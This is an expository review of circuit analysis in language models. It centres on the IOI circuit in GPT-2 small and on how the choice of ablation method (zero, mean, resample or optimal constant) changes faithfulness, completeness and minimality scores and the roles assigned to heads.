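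Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions that people can often interpret. In layer 5, three such directions mattered for IOI, and all three seemed to respond to a repeated name that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

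They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one experiment, the replacements came from sentences with different names and with extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but the repeated name had appeared on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. In another experiment, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and this preserved just 43%.

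The first result counts against distance as the signal, because the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that these layers depend on the word "and" itself and not just on which name came first. This fits the behavior of the induction heads, which attend to the token after the subject's first mention. That token is "and" only when the subject comes first. But the 43% that survived is large, so position relative to "and" may not be the whole signal.

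Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched the stream at END, after layer 8, for a single direction that carries the signal between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They swapped the stream's component along this direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The swap lowered the logit difference by 141% on average, enough to reverse the model's preference. Swapping the whole stream at that point lowered it by 124%.

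They also separately calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the direction found by the search was 0.78, where random directions would give about 0.03. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction found by the search, so their output matches what the name movers read. This match is stronger evidence for the connection than a change in the final answer.

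The same search also found a misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP. Swapping along it lowered the logit difference by 47%, although swapping the MLP's entire activation raised it by 8%, a slight improvement. About half of this direction varies with the order of the names, but that half has no effect on the output because the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero. The other half can affect the output but barely varies between normal sentences. Swapping along the combined direction uses the variation in the first half to push the second to unusual values. When Makelov and colleagues removed the first half, the effect fell to 13.5%. A researcher who relied only on the 47% figure might have given this MLP a role that it doesn't have.

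Merullo and colleagues found the connection in the model's weights. They split each head's $W_O W_V$ into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In every S-inhibition head, one component's output matched what head 9.9 reads to compute its attention scores noticeably more closely than the others did. Deleting that component from 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 reduced 9.9's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, but deleting it from 7.3 had little effect.

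They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of that component's output direction. At one end of the range of multiples, head 9.9 attended less to the first name, and at the other end it attended less to the second, regardless of what the names were. The replacement contains nothing from the sentence, so the direction itself must encode "first" or "second". Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, similarly found that signals between IOI heads are very often confined to a few such components.

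### What the original study left unverified

Wang and colleagues list several checks they didn't have time to run. To confirm that the duplicate-token heads detect repetition, they would have tested whether the query and key matrices give a high score when two tokens match, and whether the value and output matrices copy the position of the earlier token. Merullo and colleagues later supplied part of this evidence for head 3.0. Two of its components closely match what the S-inhibition heads read, and on random text the directions these components write separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well. This supports the label "duplicate-token head", but it doesn't show how 3.0 finds the match.

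The induction heads' name describes what they do on random text, but not their role in the IOI circuit. On random text, they promote the token that followed the current one last time. At the second "John", that would be "went" or "and", which wouldn't help the model choose a name at the end of the sentence. In the IOI circuit, their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested the usual function and showed by patching that the model uses the output for something else, but they didn't investigate how the heads produce the position signal or check in the weights that the previous-token heads supply the induction heads' keys. When Merullo and colleagues made this check for heads 4.11 and 5.5, no component stood out as it had for the other connections. That doesn't contradict the patching result, since the information could be spread over many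 components.

No MLP has a role in the circuit, although the model can't do the task without them. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the others together lowers it to −1.1. Since MLPs respond as usual during path patching, one of them could contribute to the effect of any path in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also don't fully understand why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

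Wang and colleagues tested their account by designing sentences that should confuse the model. If the circuit works by avoiding repeated names, repeating the right answer too should cause mistakes. They added a short sentence repeating the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of each example. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the mistakes.

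The prediction was right, but the model still preferred "Mary" in 77% of the sentences. These sentences repeat both names, so a rule that discards every repeated name would have left the model with no name to choose. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". None of the sentences that Wang and colleagues used for patching repeats both names, so the roles they assigned don't explain how the model still tends to choose correctly.

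## Removing everything outside the circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Path patching tests a circuit's connections one or a few at a time. A list of heads built this way might still omit heads the task needs, or include heads that contribute nothing. To check the list as a whole, researchers keep the listed heads, ablate all the others and compare what remains with the full model.

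Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the IOI circuit. They defined the circuit by token position as well as by head, so head 8.6, which belongs to it only at END, was still ablated at every other position. The 26 heads at their chosen positions make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The MLPs ran as usual, so the result shows only whether these heads are enough when every MLP is available.

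### The three criteria

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the heads in $K$ also removed.

A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is *complete* if the circuit and the model stay close when both lose the same heads, whichever heads those are. This incompleteness score should be small for every $K \subseteq C$:

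$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

It is *minimal* if every head $v$ makes a difference in at least one situation. For each head, there should be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ that makes this score large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness and minimality with a hypothetical model. It contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that share no parts and whose results are combined by an OR operation, so either one is enough for the right answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ will measure a faithfulness gap of zero and have no reason to look for $C_2$. But if the researcher removes $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores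 3, which gives an incompleteness score of 3.

Now suppose the researcher has found both $C_1$ and $C_2$. Removing a head from $C_1$ does not change the score while $C_2$ is working, so the head looks unnecessary. If the researcher first removes $C_2$ (setting $K = C_2$), removing the same head lowers the score from 3 to 0. This is why the definition of minimality allows other heads to be removed first.

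A network can implement this kind of OR simply. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x - y)$ is 1 when either is 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that none of the three automated search methods tried on a small example found both inputs.

### The scores of the IOI circuit

The 26-head IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads, and its gap was 0.1. The effects of these omissions probably partly cancel, since negative name movers lower the logit difference and most of the other omitted heads raise it. Faithfulness alone is therefore no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit.

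Completeness is harder to measure, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried removing ten random subsets, and each group of heads in turn, from both the circuit and the model. The 26-head circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's every time. The 13-head circuit's logit difference fell far below the model's, because other heads in the model could replace the removed ones.

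They then searched for bad cases with a greedy procedure. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random, removes the one with the largest effect, and repeats. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The 13-head circuit had similarly large scores, so the hardest test doesn't separate the two circuits. (The main text describes the search as maximising the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score. If they ran it as printed, a direct search might find even larger gaps.)

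One of the sets from the greedy search consists of a negative name mover (10.7), an induction head (5.5) and both previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11). The other sets Wang and colleagues list also mix heads from several groups. $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ differ only in whether the components outside the circuit are working. A large gap between them therefore means that heads with no label strongly affect the answer once the heads in $K$ are removed.

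This means that the labels aren't a complete list of the heads that can do each job, and that they don't reliably predict what happens when heads from several groups are missing. Each label can still be correct, including the label of head 2.2 as a previous-token head.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues had to choose a suitable $K$ for each head. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's normal value. These are some of the results:

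| Head | Label | Heads already removed | Before | After | Change, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 0.10 | "fuzzy" duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

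Because the score is an absolute value, head 9.6 passes even though removing it raises the logit difference. The score is also a poor guide to how well supported a head's label is. Head 0.10 has one of the least supported labels in the circuit, but it scores more than twice as high as head 3.0, whose label has much better support.

### Problems with the definitions

The formulas don't always match the ordinary meanings of their names. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* considers a model in which node A does the whole task and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit with all three nodes counts as minimal because removing either constant node alone ruins the output, even though removing both leaves it unchanged. The circuit with A and only the +1 node counts as incomplete, and removing the +1 node makes it complete. The paper also notes that completeness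 includes faithfulness as the special case where $K$ is empty, so an unfaithful circuit is also incomplete.

Later papers often use "completeness" for a single test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it does about as much damage as ablating the entire model. This checks the original criterion only at $K = C$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that researchers made the switch because testing too few subsets gives unreliable estimates. The new test takes much less compute, and it would detect the missing $C_2$ in the OR example, but it doesn't test mixed sets like those from the greedy search.

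The IOI circuit has problems even here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of its 26 heads reduced the logit difference more than replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found the same pattern when they took replacement values from another prompt, but not when they used zeros.

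Shi and colleagues also turned the criteria into statistical tests of a circuit's connections. If a circuit were equivalent to the model, the circuit and the model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The IOI circuit failed this test. It also failed a test of minimality, and they could cut about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with every head passing the earlier test, since a head can matter through only some of its connections. The circuit is still far from arbitrary, because it was more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

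### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, asked how much of a faithfulness score comes from the circuit and how much from the way researchers test it. They describe an ablation method by six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or into separate queries, keys and values
- whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths from input to output
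- what replacement value to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore a run on a comparison prompt
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they reviewed all made different combinations of these choices. For the IOI circuit, they varied several of them, along with the sentences and the way of averaging, and measured the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit kept:

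| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | rises from 87% to nearly 150% |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | falls |
| Stop treating token positions separately | falls |
| Average over more reference sentences | rises |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | higher than when the answer comes first |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | rises substantially |

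The first change matters most for the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. They specified which heads connect to which, but their test removed only heads. It therefore left intact every connection between heads in the circuit, including some the circuit doesn't contain, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. Removing those extra connections too gives a score of nearly 150%, which is a worse match to the model than 87%, because the ideal is 100%.

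The order of averaging matters because the model is much more confident on some sentences than on others. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 5 and 1.5. The averages are identical, so Wang and colleagues' method gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 83% and 300%, which average 192%. Some real sentences had scores above 10,000%. The circuit resembles the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences with the largest mismatch and found that the IOI circuit could diverge from the model even on ordinary examples of the task.

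Miller and colleagues needed only about four reference sentences to reproduce the 87%, and more sentences gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few sentences still favors particular wrong names. The results of Wang and colleagues also contain a discrepancy, which they don't explain. In the first row of the minimality table above, no head has been removed, so the 2.62 should be the score of the whole circuit, but it is 74% of the model's logit difference, not 87%.

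Other circuits were just as sensitive, including one in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With resample ablation, its accuracy fell to zero, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. This result doesn't contradict the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

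### Stating the circuit together with the ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method as well as the prompts. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position, the model outputs the share of the tokens so far that are "x". One of its heads needs to know each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Zero ablation of the connection that supplies this information destroys it, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then judged search methods that used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both and had every method ablate connections, all three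 search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that a sufficiently clear question determines the right ablation. For instance, a researcher who wants to find out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. The authors agreed that this was the point they had wanted to make. Another comment was that "mean ablation" is not fully specified without a reference set. An average over ordinary web text would also remove the signal that a name is due, so it should work as well as zero for that purpose. The authors accepted this correction.

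On this view, a circuit is a claim of the form "these heads are enough when everything else has these values". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) states its circuits this way, taking all replacement values from a comparison prompt, and warns that other choices can change the results. With mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00, while another scores 0.92.

The reply works well for the replacement value, but not for everything in the table. A researcher with a clear question about IOI would have no reason to average over four sentences instead of a hundred, and large errors on individual sentences are still a problem when the average is good.

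Sometimes the ablation also does part of the circuit's work. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names, like those Wang and colleagues had used to confuse the model:

| Sentences | Model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
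| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model because of how the test isolates it. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John", so the test ablates them at the second "Mary", and nothing there can mark "Mary" as repeated. Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John", and the name movers avoid that name. On ordinary IOI sentences only "John" is repeated, so this problem doesn't arise and a good score can't reveal it.

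### What group tests add to a head's role

Most of the labels in the IOI circuit describe steps in a chain. If the heads pass information along that chain, they should be able to do most of the task without the other 118 heads. They did in the original test, and no experiment on a single head or path could have shown this.

Removing a whole group of heads from the isolated circuit can also support the group's label. Without its four S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference is only 0.24, as expected if the name movers depend on them. Without the two previous-token heads it is 1.31, which makes sense because the duplicate-token heads can still supply the position of the first "John".

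However, none of the three formulas includes the groups' names, so swapping two names would leave every score the same. For example, the induction heads' output serves a different purpose in this task than their name suggests, but the circuit scores 87% under either description.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how many circuits and interpretations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 ways to label its units as logic gates that fitted their activations.

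Interventions narrow down the possible explanations, but not necessarily to one. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different arrangements. A language model could have fewer valid explanations, since training a network on several functions at once reduced their number. But the reduction levelled off after four functions, and nobody can run the same count on GPT-2.

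A group test can check labels if the labels determine which activations to swap. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of this kind. If a researcher says that a component detects even numbers, replacing its activation with one from any other even number must leave the output unchanged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) treats causal scrubbing as the standard to aim for but uses mean ablation, because even the part of causal scrubbing that concerns irrelevant components proved much harder to satisfy. Wang and colleagues similarly swapped names and positions in the S-inhibition heads, and the results ruled out a label that mentions only the position.

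## The same heads under different replacement values

Miller and colleagues showed that the replacement value can change the score of a whole circuit. To test whether it also changes their conclusions about particular heads, researchers have to keep the model and the heads the same and vary only the replacement value.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Setting them to zero lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation across samples of problems, which was about 6 in each case. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of each head's output. Since this helped very little, most of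 the damage probably came from losing the varying part, which is the only part that could depend on the numbers in a problem.

### Reasoning heads and base heads

The choice of replacement value mattered more in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which looked for heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. The paper compared the circuits of a Qwen maths model with those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. It used "reasoning heads" for heads found only in the DeepSeek model's circuits and "base heads" for those found only in the Qwen model's.

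In a pilot, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind in the DeepSeek model and tested it on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Both sets lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They therefore used zero ablation for the main experiments, with sets of about 5 to 10 heads:

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
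| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Base heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

The pilot result suggests that the parts of the two sets' outputs that vary between problems matter about equally for AMC problems. Zero ablation also removes the constant parts. If two sets have different effects when zero-ablated but not when mean-ablated, the difference has to involve the constant parts, which are the same for every problem and so can't contain the steps of any particular solution. A difference that appears only under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that one set does the reasoning.

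However, a mean is hard to define for this kind of text. Park and colleagues averaged each head's output separately at each token position. In the IOI templates, a given position always has the same grammatical role, but the 300th token of one solution may be in the middle of an equation while the 300th token of another is in the final answer. The average mixes the two, so anything a head routinely does inside equations counts as variation, and mean ablation removes it. Park and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on the mean. The pilot's results could reflect either a poor reference set or two sets of heads that really are equally important.

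Zero ablation did affect the two sets differently, but not consistently in the expected direction. On the AMC and GPQA, removing the base heads did more harm than removing the reasoning heads. The reasoning heads mattered more on AIME, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.4-point gap in 2024 amounts to one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, removing either set raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

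The main text describes a change in performance as "strong causal evidence" that the heads are a critical part of the new reasoning circuits. The appendix describes a large drop only as "evidence of necessity under complete removal", which the results support better. The distinction matters for the trivia heads because a model that scores zero on everything has probably lost something it needs to write any coherent answer.

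### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, meaning they are about equally common in the model's training data.

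The study used an automated search called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose resampling barely changes the output. Running it three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed set, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so each band seemed to have some connections of its own.

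To test whether these connections do anything special for their band, Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that the search had selected in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much the accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. Everything outside the circuit got replacement values. These are the average gains in percentage points, with the circuit's own condition first and the others second:

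| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

Under resampling, the connections helped their own condition slightly more, a statistically significant advantage in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation, the advantage wasn't significant in any model (p from 0.094 to 0.211). Under zero ablation, it nearly disappeared, and in two models it reversed slightly. Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage comes from the resampled values, not from a real difference in how the model processes the bands.

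That explanation is possible, because the search used resampled values, with replacement words from the same band as the originals, and may have kept connections that suit those particular values. But the other two columns give it little support. With zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models get fewer than 1 in 200 answers right, which leaves almost no room for an advantage to show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger than under resampling (6.8 points against 1.6 in Pythia-410M, for example). It fails the significance test, presumably because it varies more from circuit to circuit. When Makou and colleagues added a fifth band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three runs for every model.

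The paper makes a similar point about a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are": a result that is significant under one intervention and not under another doesn't show that the two disagree. Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage under resampling, and that advantage was close to zero under the other two methods. But when the methods were compared directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests.

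Their broader conclusion, that they have no reliable evidence of different computations for different bands, has better support elsewhere in the study:

- Under resampling, the supposedly specific connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own.
- About nine in ten of these connections appeared in only one of the three searches on the same condition, so most of them look like accidents of the search.
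- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.
- When they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, those models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Copying between prompts from the same band worked no better.

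They also checked that their method could detect specialisation where it exists. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In one of these models, mean-ablating the attention heads in the last three of its four layers reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left the memorised answers intact. Mean-ablating the MLPs in those layers reduced the memorised answers to 20% and barely affected copying. In the six models that passed this check, the connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

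Reassuringly for assigning roles, the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, which carry out the copying, were 85% to 100% shared across conditions. The band-specific connections more often involved heads that attend mainly to the first token or spread their attention widely. A researcher who compared only lists of connections might have given some of those heads the role of "copying rare words".

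### Removing a set of heads and keeping only that set

The choice of replacement value also matters more when more heads are replaced. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) searched two Llama models for heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, then tested those heads on Indonesian and four related languages with much less written material, such as Javanese and Buginese. The circuits they found contain about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 53 of the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

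They measured two things. *Knockout* is the percentage of the model's accuracy that disappears when they ablate the chosen heads. *Faithfulness* is the percentage that remains when they ablate all the other heads. For comparison they used other sets of the same size, including heads whose relevance score was close to zero and random heads from outside the circuit. Averaged over the five languages, the results were:

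| Model and heads | Knockout, mean | Knockout, zero | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 37% | 35% | 89% | 57% |
| 1B, near-zero relevance | 3% | 4% | 61% | 44% |
| 1B, random | 14% | 19% | 62% | 55% |
| 3B, circuit | 30% | 16% | 91% | 64% |
| 3B, near-zero relevance | 6% | 6% | 62% | 70% |
| 3B, random | 3% | −2% | 62% | 52% |

The circuit had the highest average knockout score under both mean and zero ablation. Nur'aini and colleagues had selected it partly for its faithfulness and knockout scores under mean ablation, so it was bound to do fairly well on those. The zero-ablation result is useful because they hadn't selected the circuit for its scores under that method.

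Faithfulness was much less stable. Under zero ablation, the 3B model kept more of its accuracy with only the near-zero heads intact (70%) than with only the circuit (64%). This doesn't mean that the near-zero heads do the classification, since removing them lowered accuracy by only 6%. Measuring faithfulness in this model requires replacing about 620 heads at once, and zero ablation removes the constant part of each head's output. The few remaining heads then operate under conditions that never occur in a normal run.

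A high faithfulness score can also come from guessing. The task has three labels, so a model that always gives the same label is right about a third of the time. If the full model were right half the time, this constant answer would score about 67% faithfulness. Under mean ablation, the comparison sets kept almost the same share of accuracy within each language whichever heads they contained, as you would expect if the model had stopped using the text. Nur'aini and colleagues treat knockout as the more informative score here, which seems right.

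In the 3B model, zero ablation of the circuit did about half as much damage as mean ablation, although zero ablation is usually described as the harsher method. This is possibly because the heads' average output favors one of the labels. Mean ablation removes the variation in their output, but the average can still push the model towards that label. Zero ablation removes the average too, so the other heads determine the label.

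### The constant that does least harm

*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, proposes a way to avoid this kind of side effect. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component, and replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;\, h = a)\big)\big]$$

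Here $M(x)$ gives the full model's next-token probabilities, and $M(x; h=a)$ gives those probabilities when the head's output is fixed at $a$. The KL divergence measures how far the second set is from the first. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the rest of the model were linear and the error were a squared distance, the mean would already be the best constant.

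They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm: *deletion*, the loss of information about the prompt, and *spoofing*, the insertion of wrong or inconsistent information. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, each right for half of the prompts, and relies entirely on one head to determine which is right. Without the head's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If replacing the head's output with zero happens to make the model give the first answer a probability of 99%, the average loss is 2.31 nats. Deletion accounts for 0.69 of this, and spoofing for the remaining 1.61 or so.

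Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense" because it gives the smallest effect of any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses. Resampling from an unrelated prompt amounts to trying constants at random, and their average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Any extra harm under another such method must therefore be spoofing.

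They measured the effect of ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

| Replacement | Average loss | Typical share left under the optimal constant | Rank correlation with matched resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.041 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample, unrelated IOI prompt | 0.056 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Resample, same sentence with other names | 0.030 | 89% | – |
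| Optimal constant | 0.004 | – | 0.91 |

For the median component, a better constant would remove about two thirds of the effect measured under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the effect measured under zero ablation. The ranking of components under optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking under matched resampling, in which the comparison prompt differs from the original only in the names. The proof doesn't cover matched resampling, because a matched prompt still contains information about the original sentence.

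Li and Janson also searched for the best IOI circuit with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, separately for each kind of replacement. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with matched resampling, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with unrelated resampling. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better with circuits found by search when optimal constants were used. The best circuit of the same size then had 29% less loss than the hand-found circuit, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less.

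In a third test, they removed the subject of a factual prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", and restored a few attention layers at the last token to see which ones recovered the answer. When they removed the subject with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With random noise, the usual method, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The recovery was therefore more clearly concentrated in a few layers with the optimal constant than with noise.

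### What the best constant leaves out

The proof shows that the optimal constant is the right answer to Li and Janson's question, but for several kinds of role, that is the wrong question to ask about a head.

A head may contribute to a task by writing the same output on every prompt, such as a signal that a name comes next. The optimal constant can equal that output, so the head's measured importance is zero. Like mean ablation, this method can find the heads that determine whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John", but it misses the heads that make the model predict a name rather than some other word.

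Spoofing can also be useful evidence. Wang and colleagues learned what the S-inhibition heads send by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the names in a different order, which made the model rank the wrong name higher. Researchers choose an optimal constant to prevent spoofing, so using one here could show that the model needs the heads, but not whether they send a name or a position.

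The measured importance also depends on how often each answer occurs. In the two-answer example, suppose the first answer is right for 95% of the prompts instead of half. If some constant makes the model give that answer a probability of 95%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats. The head has the same function as before, but its measured importance is lower because the model can predict the answer better without it on these prompts.

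Li and Janson's loss has a further limitation, whichever replacement they use. It compares the ablated model with the original model rather than with the right answer, so any change counts as harm. This has an advantage, because a circuit then has to include heads that make the model's answers worse. But a name mover and a negative name mover both get positive scores, so the loss doesn't show that they push in opposite directions, whereas the logit difference does.

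For each circuit, gradient descent fits 64 constants for every ablated head and 768 for every ablated MLP. These constants are the same for every prompt, but they can supply whatever the excluded components normally contribute to the task as a whole. The circuit's low loss therefore depends on both its connections and the fitted constants. The constants must also be refitted for every candidate circuit, which makes the method impractical for searches such as ACDC that test connections one at a time.

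### Which replacement answers which question

| Replacement | Question about a head | What a large effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Can the model do without everything the head writes? | The trained model depends on the head's output, possibly only on its constant part |
| Mean | Does the model need what varies across the reference prompts? | The head's output differs between these prompts in a way that matters |
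| Resample | Does the answer change if the head gets its output from a chosen other prompt? | Something that differs between the two prompts affects the answer through this head |
| Optimal constant | How much must the model lose if the head can't tell it anything about the prompt? | No fixed output can stand in for the head on this task |

Zero ablation works well for deciding which heads to delete from a model, because a deleted head writes nothing. It is a poor default for studying roles, because zero is an arbitrary value, as Li and Subramani also note, and zeroing a head changes how LayerNorm scales the rest of the residual stream. Resampling is the most useful of the four for testing what information a head sends, if the two prompts differ only in the property of interest.

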